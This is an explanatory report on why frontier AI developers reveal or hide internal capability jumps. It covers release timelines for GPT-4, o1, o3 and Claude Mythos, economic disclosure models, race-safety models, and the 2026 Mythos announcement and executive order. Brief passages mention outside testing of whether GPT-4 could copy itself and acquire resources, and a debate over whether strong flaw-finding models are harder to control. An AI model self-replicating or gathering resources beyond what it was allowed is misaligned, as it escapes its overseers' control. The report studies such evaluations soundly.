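# Why AI developers disclose or conceal internal capability jumps

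## What an internal capability jump is and who learns of it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their employees use and test each new model for weeks or months before customers can, and during that time outsiders learn nearly everything they know about it from the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how California, New York and the European Union now ask for reports on the risks of models in internal use. Developers still largely decide what the public hears about these models and when.

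That choice matters more now that models do part of the work of AI research. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, and so improve quickly without releasing a new product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public products, because decisions inside the company determine which models the public later gets and how soon. Whether a developer making unusually fast progress this way would tell anyone depends on its incentives as much as on the law.

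An internal capability jump is an advance in what a developer's unreleased models can do that is large compared with the recent trend. The capability gap is how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, usually given in months. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research. Some writers use the term only for models that are available to no one but the company's own staff. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the company and are also on sale. The wider sense is better here because a model keeps contributing to research after customers get it.

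### From the end of training to public release

Outsiders can follow the development of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, more closely than that of any other model. It began with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the launch, puts the end of training in August 2022. At that point only people at OpenAI could know what the model could do, and even they had a rough picture. A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use, and OpenAI's expert testers struggled to get the behaviour they were looking for from the base version. Further training on human judgements of good answers made the model easier to use and its abilities easier to see.

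People inside a company don't all know the same things either. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, notes that companies limit knowledge of some projects to certain employees. Buck guesses that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. Insiders also misjudge what they have. Buck says the reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who had worked on it.

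Restricted access came next, and for GPT-4 it started almost at once. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity and chemistry to law and education. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, got early versions to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The center could not train the model further, and it never had the version released to the public, which was better at some of the relevant skills. Some commercial partners also used GPT-4 before launch, since the system card reports their impressions of building with it.

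OpenAI also hired outside forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's launch would affect the race among AI developers. They expected that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI was treating publicity as a hazard separate from the hazard of letting people use the model. The public got the publicity and the model at the same time, with a launch statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison dates to 14 March 2023.

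Later models have gone through much the same stages, with different people involved. In December 2024 OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* listed the American and British government safety institutes among its testers and invited independent researchers to apply. The remaining work before release is mostly engineering. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes weeks spent teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it on important tasks. The stages also overlap. Anthropic had its Mythos model in wide internal use while still developing it, then gave it to selected organisations without a general release.

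### Telling a jump from ordinary progress

Nearly every new model beats the last one, so a jump has to be judged against a trend. The trend forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a fair example of ordinary progress. That month the safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without very large jumps. The same post gives a horizon of eight hours by that date as an example of what very fast progress might have looked like.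 GPT-5's horizon was around two hours, according to Delaney and Acharya (2025) in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Getting from two hours to eight takes two doublings, so an eight-hour model in August 2025 would have been about nine months ahead of even that year's faster trend. If a developer had had such a model internally, it would have been an internal capability jump under any definition.

A real example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a model that learns through trial and error to work through a problem in writing before answering. Buck describes it as much better than earlier models in some areas, and OpenAI had it for most of a year before the public did. A jump can be confined to one area, such as mathematics or hacking, while the model's other abilities stay roughly on trend. An average across many tests will then understate the jump.

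The baseline also moves. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, found that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Two of the three forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months, one to four months and the other to four and a half. Progress that would have been startling in 2023 was now expected. A developer can also pull ahead without any sudden leap if its rate of improvement rises and stays high. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). Such a rise is also a break from trend, but it takes months of measurements to establish, and staff with access to internal data will notice it well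 before anyone else.

### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

Disclosure here means telling someone outside the company what a model can do, while release means letting outsiders use it. The two usually happen on the same day, but OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and made it generally available on 16 April 2025, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 explained*. Willison, taking notes during the broadcast of the announcement, recorded a chart on which o3 scored 96.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 83.3% for o1. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI also disclosed that a model had reached gold-medal level at the leading international mathematics contest, and Delaney and Acharya expected months to pass before its release.

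A developer can also release a product without disclosing much about the model behind it. Buck expects companies to sell more finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, whose users cannot easily tell what the underlying model is doing. A developer can instead sell a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one and keep the larger one for internal use. Customers who judge the developer's progress by the smaller model could then underestimate it.

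Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, bases a policy on the distinction in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) He wants developers past a certain level to publish their best internal scores and the case for believing the models safe, while keeping the weights, the numbers that make up the model, away from terrorists. Rivals would learn something from this, but Kokotajlo thinks they would race about as hard anyway, and that China's government would find out by spying regardless of what the American public was told.

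How much rivals learn depends on what the developer reveals. Even revealing only that a model exists has a disclosure cost, meaning a loss that follows from revealing a true fact, because competitors hear of a new training run well before release and can plan around it. Rivals learn more if the developer also publishes test scores. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report results on public tests of research and programming skill, so that outsiders can spot jumps where they would be most dangerous. However, these tests take a lot of computing power to run, and the best models may soon reach the maximum score.

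A developer can go further and describe the model's effect on research, such as how much faster staff work with it or what share of the company's computing power now goes to internal use. This is the most informative category for anyone worried about AI systems building better AI systems. It is also awkward to publish, because revealing a sharp shift of computing power towards internal research might push competitors to do the same, and admitting that models run for long stretches with little supervision could attract regulators. The last category is the method behind an advance, which a rival can copy. OpenAI was secretive at first about training models to reason in writing. Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew.

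Developers need not disclose this information to everyone at once. Charnock and colleagues propose that they give the public summaries and keep the sensitive detail for regulators and for auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has done something similar by showing METR internal documents and answering its questions about risk. A confidential audit is also one way to let outsiders verify a disclosure without trusting the developer, which they cannot do when given only a score for an unreleased model.

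Government has a limited view of internal jumps. The America First Policy Institute points out that the voluntary testing scheme President Trump set up in June 2026 covers models that a developer plans to release outside the company, which leaves its treatment of purely internal models unclear. It adds that officials have no view at all into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, that have never released anything. Investors hear things because laboratories need their money. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described laboratories that must raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations to do it. Rivals keep up fairly well, though hardly anyone means to inform them. Buck, for example, gets good gossip about one company from friends who work at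 another.

### How far ahead internal models have been

The dates for three OpenAI models give the firmest record of the delay between a model's existence and the public's knowledge of it.

| Model | Existed inside OpenAI | Announced | First public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 | September 2024, as a preview |
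| o3 | December 2024 or earlier | December 2024 | April 2025 |

GPT-4 was therefore about seven months old when the public heard of it. Some accounts, including *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), put the gap at six months, which is also how long OpenAI says it spent on safety work before the launch. The wait for o1 was at least ten months, counting from the first sign of a project then known as Q*. The four-month delay for o3 was different because the public knew the model's scores throughout and was waiting only for its release.

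Estimates for the whole industry rest on much less evidence. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project in 2025, estimated that a capability usually exists for roughly three to nine months before it is announced. Kokotajlo called this a guess and gave no calculation. The post had been in draft for a year, so the guess may fit the period of GPT-4 and o1 better than 2025. The America First Policy Institute states that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It gives no method or source for the figure, and the only example it gives near that claim, o3, had a delay twice as long.

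The drop from one estimate to the other is still plausible. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, by Maheshwari and colleagues' count, or about a month, by Buck's. Both periods are far shorter than OpenAI's with GPT-4. Buck's headline figure of 2.5 months is how far into the future an outsider would have to see to be as well informed as an employee. It covers safety practices and training methods as well as what the models can do, so it isn't further evidence of the drop.

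Competition is the most likely reason for the narrowing. OpenAI had time to wait before releasing GPT-4, which then held the longest lead that Epoch AI, a research group, has found on its index of model capability. By 2026 no developer had a comparable lead. From January of that year, even open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI. If a developer level with its rivals held back a model for seven months, a free equivalent might be available by the time it launched. That equivalent might take slightly longer to appear than the four-month average suggests, because open models probably learned partly from the outputs of released closed models, and they can't learn from a model that is kept internal. Holding back a model also costs revenue, which companies raising tens of billions of dollars need to show.

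The same reasoning explains how the gap could open again. Buck argues that a company would be under less pressure to release its models if they were speeding up its research and it felt sure of its lead. Many researchers expected something like this before it was visible. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. In 12 of the interviews, the reason given was that release would help competitors. In 10, it was that computing power is scarce and serving customers leaves less of it for research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. The sample was small, relied partly on personal referrals, and included only 25 of the 182 people invited, so it is more useful as a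 source of informed reasons than as a poll.

By mid-2026 the America First Policy Institute judged that the gap was probably widening, because developers had begun to give their strongest models only to selected partners. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Faster progress would also widen the gap even if release delays stayed the same. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is twice the old pace, at which a two-month delay covers as much progress as four months used to.

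## The economics of choosing to disclose

A developer with an unusually good unreleased model is worth more than investors think. Since about 1980, economists have studied what a company in this position would tell buyers or investors, mostly with other industries in mind. Their first answer was that it would reveal everything it knew, good or bad. Later work found several reasons for companies to withhold information, most of which apply to AI developers.

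### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can leave the box unlabelled or promise "at least" some number, but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they infer that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the true number.

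The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose a developer's progress on unreleased models is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and investors pay whatever they expect that number to be. If only developers above 90 disclosed, investors would pay 45 for a silent one, the average for the rest. Every silent developer above 45 would then gain by disclosing. Once they did, investors would pay only 22.5 for a silent developer, so those between 22.5 and 45 would disclose too. This continues until every developer that has made any progress discloses. Economists call this unravelling.

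Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result without these steps. Investors who understand the situation are right on average. No developer has to accept a price below its true value, because it can prove that value. Since investors never undervalue a developer and are right on average, they can't overvalue one either, so they value even silent developers correctly. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

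The argument holds only if the seller is honest, buyers can check every claim for free, and disclosure costs the seller nothing. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom admits that this assumption is extreme, since it amounts to letting buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". On the other hand, Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with the same buyers again, which makes concealment as tempting as possible. A company that must return to its investors every year has more reason to be open than the apple seller.

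Even under these assumptions, buyers with limited attention may hear only part of the truth. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many pieces of data and the buyer can absorb only a few. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the weakest item presented. A developer choosing which test scores to put on a launch chart is in much the same position.

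### How a disclosure cost stops the unravelling

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version. The cost, c, can be the expense of producing and verifying the information or the loss from letting rivals have it. A company discloses if its value minus c is at least what investors would pay for it if it stayed silent. A company exactly at the threshold, T, is indifferent between the two, so:

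T − c = E[v | v ≤ T]

The right-hand side is the average value of all companies at or below the threshold.

In this reference's own example, v is again uniform between 0 and 100, and disclosure costs 10. Silent developers lie between 0 and T, so they are worth T/2 on average. The condition becomes T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20. Developers above 20 disclose, and investors pay 10 for a silent one. A developer at 15 would have only 5 left after disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 10. The threshold is twice the cost, so a higher cost lets more developers stay silent, and at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

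Ordinary companies seem to behave as if disclosure were costly. Smith cites studies in which companies redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, and in which managers refused to answer questions about amounts, places and dates. But managers volunteer bad news more often than the models can explain. Smith says this is probably because the models assume managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for keeping quiet.

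### Why the largest jumps may stay hidden

If disclosure costs the same however good the news is, only the weakest developers keep quiet and every large advance becomes public. Smith repeats the common criticism that the cost should depend on how good the news is. This matters a great deal for AI, because news of a model far ahead of the trend might lead rivals to redirect their research or a government to intervene, while news of a model slightly ahead is unlikely to change anyone's plans.

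Suppose disclosure costs 10 for developers worth up to 80 and 60 for those worth more. A developer worth 100 would have 40 left after disclosing, and the others above 80 would have less. If investors pay more than 40 for a silent developer, every developer above 80 will stay silent.

To see whether investors would pay that much, work out who is silent. There are the developers from 0 to T, who are worth T/2 on average, and the developers from 80 to 100, who are worth 90 on average. The price of a silent developer is the average over both groups, weighted by their size. It must also equal T − 10, because a developer at the threshold still pays only 10 to disclose:

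T − 10 = (T × T/2 + 20 × 90) / (T + 20)

Multiplying out gives T² + 20T − 4,000 = 0, so T is about 54 and the price is about 44. Because the price is above 40, the developers above 80 stay silent, as assumed.

| Progress, v | Disclosure costs 10 for everyone | Disclosure costs 60 above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | Silent, priced at 10 | Silent, priced at 44 |
| 20 to 54 | Disclose | Silent, priced at 44 |
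| 54 to 80 | Disclose | Disclose |
| 80 to 100 | Disclose | Silent, priced at 44 |

Developers with the largest jumps now conceal them, which benefits developers worth less than about 54. About 27% of silent developers have made a very large advance, so investors can no longer treat silence as a sign of failure. A developer worth 30 used to disclose and keep 20 after the cost of disclosure, but now it stays silent and gets 44. A developer worth 95 also gets 44, because outsiders can't tell the two apart. That is less than half of what it is worth, but disclosing would leave it with only 35.

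Other outcomes are possible at a cost of 60. If investors paid only 10 for a silent developer, everyone above 20 would disclose, including those who had to pay 60 to do it, and 10 would be the right price. A third outcome has a price of about 24. Every developer does at least as well at the table's price of 44 as at either of these, and Smith shows that companies rank the outcomes in the same way when the cost is flat. If the cost for the largest jumps rises above 70, only the outcome in the table remains. Very sceptical investors could therefore force developers to disclose large jumps, but only if the cost of disclosing them were not too high.

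Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer that gives a similar result in a more general setting. In the model, another party, such as a regulator or a competitor deciding whether to enter a market, can take an action that harms the company, and is more likely to take it when the company's news is better. In some outcomes, the company discloses only moderate values.

### Whether good news helps or discourages rivals

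The example holds only if revealing a large advance hurts the company, which is not always true. Smith suggests asking whether good news for a company is good or bad news for its competitors. If a company shows that it has a technical lead nobody else can use, competitors may invest less, which gives the company a second benefit from disclosing. If it shows that a market is bigger than people thought, competitors invest more, which hurts the company.

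News of an internal capability jump may discourage weaker competitors by showing that the developer is ahead, but it also tells stronger ones where to look by showing that the advance is possible. Smith classes news of technological progress as discouraging. That fits an invention with a secure patent better than it fits AI, where other developers can often work out a method once they know that one exists. OpenAI's early secrecy about training models to reason in writing suggests that it was worried about competitors doing this.

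How much the news matters also depends on what rivals would have done without it. In Darrough and Stoughton's 1990 model, which Smith also summarises, an established company faces one possible entrant. If the entrant is likely to come in anyway, the company discloses good news to please investors. If the entrant's decision depends on what the company reveals, the company keeps some or all of the news secret. Kokotajlo thinks rival AI developers would race about as hard whatever they heard, which would make them like the entrant that is likely to come in anyway. Governments may be more like the entrant that is still deciding, because officials who have not yet decided whether to restrict a developer could be swayed by what it tells them. If so, a developer might fear regulators' reactions more than competitors', even though competitors understand the news better.

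### The incentive not to measure

A company can also stay silent when outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In one explanation, investors know that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one of them.

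The effect is easy to see with the same numbers as before. Let disclosure be free, but suppose that one developer in five has no test result. Investors value such a developer at 50, the average. The rest disclose if they are above a threshold T, which is also the price investors pay for silence:

T = [0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [0.2 + 0.8 × (T/100)]

This gives a threshold of about 31, or about 41 if half of all developers had no result. The more likely it is that a developer has no result, the more its silence is worth, though never as much as 50.

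Smith doubts that this explains why managers withhold earnings forecasts, since it is hard to see how a company could know nothing useful about its own earnings. The same objection applies to an AI developer whose staff use the new model every day. However, the mechanism also works if the company has information but can't convey it credibly. Staff may strongly suspect that a model speeds up their research without having measured the effect in a way that would convince anyone else. The tests that Charnock and colleagues want developers to report take a lot of computing power, so a developer has a defensible reason not to run them.

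A developer may even have a reason to avoid running tests. In the example with a flat cost of 10, investors value developers correctly on average, so the average price is 50 whether or not developers disclose. Four in five developers spend 10 on disclosure, an average of 8 per developer, which leaves the average developer with 42. A developer known to have run no tests would get 50 and spend nothing on disclosure. Smith makes the general point that a company facing disclosure costs would like to commit in advance to never disclosing. Running no tests is one way to make that commitment believable.

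Choosing not to test helps a developer only if outsiders can tell that it hasn't tested. If they can't, it does better by testing quietly and publishing the result only if it is good. In the example where one developer in five has no result, those with a result get 55 on average and those without one get 31. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest where a bad result would be hard to hide because, for example, an auditor would ask for it, an employee might leak it or a law would require the company to report it. A rule that makes developers publish their results but lets them decide which tests to run would strengthen that incentive.

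Whether a result is bad depends on the audience. A high score on a test of hacking ability might please investors but worry officials. A developer could therefore want to measure general programming skill, which helps sell the product, but not want to measure precisely how well the model attacks computer systems.

Smith also shows that in Dye's model, if company values follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on how good investors already expect the company to be. A developer known to be in the lead is no more likely to disclose than a laggard, because investors have already allowed for the lead. A developer's decision depends on how its latest results compare with expectations. Wider uncertainty about progress doesn't change the probability either, because it lowers the price investors put on a silent company by just enough to offset its other effects.

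### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling fails completely if buyers can't verify what sellers tell them. Grossman points out that a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world has told the patient almost nothing, because nobody can define "best" precisely or check it. Every seller can make the same claim, so the good ones can't stand out and all sellers get the same price. A developer that calls an unreleased model a breakthrough without offering evidence has the same problem. If weaker developers make similar announcements, investors will discount all of them.

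Grossman's solution is a warranty. A car's quality is hard to describe, but everyone can see whether the car breaks down, so a manufacturer can promise to pay if it does. Similarly, a lawyer can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. The seller doesn't need to explain its confidence, because it loses money if it is wrong. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers conclude that it knows something they don't.

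An AI developer could guarantee a model's performance by charging customers only for tasks the model completes, but that requires selling access to it. A model that stays inside the company is harder to guarantee, because investors who buy shares at a high price generally don't get their money back if the model disappoints. The developer therefore has to offer evidence, and the evidence that convinces investors may also be useful to competitors.

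### Telling investors while rivals listen

*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980) considers a company that needs to sell shares to pay for a promising project. It can't describe the project to investors without also describing it to competitors. If it says nothing, investors don't know how good the project is, and the company must sell its shares for less than they are worth. It loses money by staying silent even if no one finds the silence suspicious, and it loses more when it needs to raise more money.

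Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) consider companies competing in research, where a company can show investors how much it knows only by disclosing some information that rivals can use. Disclosure reduces the value of what the company keeps secret, but it can still be worthwhile. If giving up information hurts a company less when it knows more, investors can infer from a generous disclosure that the company knows more than it has revealed, so it doesn't have to reveal everything.

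The same logic applies to selling an idea. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) studies sellers whose buyers can't judge an idea before hearing it and could use it without paying afterwards. A seller can disclose part of the idea to signal its value and charge for the rest, even though the buyer can use the disclosed part for free.

An AI developer can compromise by publishing what a model can do while keeping the training method secret. Investors learn from a test score roughly how far ahead the developer is, while competitors learn only that such a score is achievable. A developer can also publish a report with the details most useful to competitors redacted. These compromises work better for a mathematics competition score, which reveals little about how to build the model, than for evidence that models are accelerating the developer's own research. To be convincing, that evidence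 might have to include how the developer uses the models and how much computing power it gives them, which is close to explaining the method. The theory therefore predicts that developers will be more open about impressive outputs than about the internal process that produced them.

In these models, staying silent hurts developers because they need to raise money. A developer that could pay for its research out of profits, or show its evidence to a few large investors under a confidentiality agreement, would have less reason to disclose, so the public would learn less.

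### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

A developer might also conceal a capability jump because it thinks rivals would respond by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this danger. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

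*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team's capability is equally likely to be any value from zero to some maximum. A disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model. If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

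Suppose all developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the payoff it loses when its rival wins. It is indifferent when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader ahead by at least e can be completely safe, while one that is barely ahead has to take almost any risk to stay in front.

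*Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information can all increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so none of them has a specific rival to beat by cutting safety a little further. The table gives this report's own calculations from the paper's model for two teams.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk with e = 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2 | Disaster risk with e = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
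|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the teams are safest when they know nothing. But real developers already know a good deal about their own models, so disclosure would move them from the second row to the third, which raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second. Disclosure can lower the risk because a team that can see it is ahead may slow down, whereas otherwise it has to allow for a rival close behind. The general finding that information is dangerous therefore isn't enough to decide whether a developer should disclose.

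The effect of disclosure also depends on what it reveals. In this model, the most dangerous news is that two teams are nearly level. If a developer revealed a very large lead, its rivals would have no chance of catching up, so it could be careful without being overtaken. But this result relies on capabilities being fixed. Rivals in the model can't copy the leader, hire its staff or raise more money after learning that they are behind. The leader also can't use its own AI to improve faster, although internal deployment makes this possible in practice.

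*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on their opponent's behaviour, their position in the race and who got ahead in the first round. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. In the race model, a reckless runner-up does no harm as long as it loses, but in a real race a developer that seems to have lost might still win. The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies because the race was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered.

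Later models change other assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes the outcome of the race uncertain, so a small lead guarantees victory only when there is almost no doubt about how the technology will develop. It also lets each country choose a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to do so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for the gap between internal and public AI models by assuming that rivals can observe a new capability only after a delay. It also assumes that the capability produces profit and risk only after the same delay, so it leaves out the risks of AI models that do AI research before release.

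The clearest reversal comes from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and they can go on racing indefinitely only when that risk is low. Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which choose their safety level once, these companies can watch each other and respond. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because a company is more willing to hold back if it can see that its rival is doing the same.

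Disclosure is most likely to make a race safer if developers are willing to slow down and can check each other's claims. A developer that disclosed alone would show its rivals how far ahead it was without learning whether they were holding back, so developers have a reason to publish comparable figures in exchange for each other's.

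## Claude Mythos and the government's response

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos in February 2026. The model was an internal capability jump, with much higher scores in programming, academic reasoning and hacking. Anthropic announced it publicly but gave almost no one access. Less than ten weeks after the announcement, a US Commerce Department order led the company to switch off the next version. Other developers could take this as a warning against disclosure, though the timing suggests that the order had more to do with releasing the model than with describing it.

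### The leak and Project Glasswing

*Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's safety document, dates the first internal version to 24 February. The public learned of the model by accident 30 days later. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 March, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft blog post that called Mythos the most powerful model the company had ever developed and said it was far ahead of any other model at hacking. A spokesperson confirmed that the model was "a step change" and that a few customers were already testing it, although Anthropic could have declined to comment.

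The leak revealed the model before Anthropic chose to and gave competitors 12 days' warning. Anthropic probably meant to disclose what leaked before long anyway, because the draft was already laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date, and described a plan to give the model to cyber defenders first. Another leaked file described a retreat at an English country house where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, so some potential customers were already going to see more than the public did.

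Anthropic made its full announcement on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model, Mythos Preview, that is better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but it published a *System Card* (2026), its first for a model without a general release.

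Outsiders can verify part of this announcement. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that already had a fix. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document's contents, so attackers can't use it to learn about the flaw. Once a fix exists and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the finding in April. This method doesn't show how much computing power or human help a discovery took, so outsiders still had to trust Anthropic about how large the advance was.

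Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations, and it gave up whatever it could have earned from a general release. The lost revenue may have been less than it seems. According to The Decoder, the leaked drafts described the model as very expensive to serve and said that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, so safety was not the only reason to wait. In return, the company got a great deal of attention. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May large companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access to Mythos and its OpenAI rival.

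### Whether the announcement was marketing

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that it has the best model in the world. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public about eight weeks after the Glasswing announcement, so it had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

Some critics thought the reaction went further than the evidence justified. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the idea that a model this good at finding flaws would be especially hard to control, since better tools for finding flaws should also help people contain new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that many people in the security business were also calmer than the politicians. But Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos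 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day of the announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps.

The fullest check was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, which combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring the ability to write exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early internal version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

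The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders a large budget to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked heavily.

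Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos's abilities were not just hype. Anthropic's claim of a leap was right about writing exploits, but much of the April announcement's impact came from the thousands of flaws the model had found, and it is still unclear how large the advance in finding flaws was. Anthropic's motive to advertise doesn't settle whether its claim is true, since in economic models of voluntary disclosure, companies reveal good news because investors will pay for it. Officials began making policy well before Epoch AI's review, which took nine weeks to arrive.

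### An executive order, a launch and a shutdown

By early May the White House was considering rules on the release of new models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that part authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

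Anthropic had helped shape this approach. It later said it had worked on it with officials for the ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work would have begun about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Telling the government about Mythos early had given the company a say in the rules it would have to follow. OpenAI, which had less to do with the original alarm, said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

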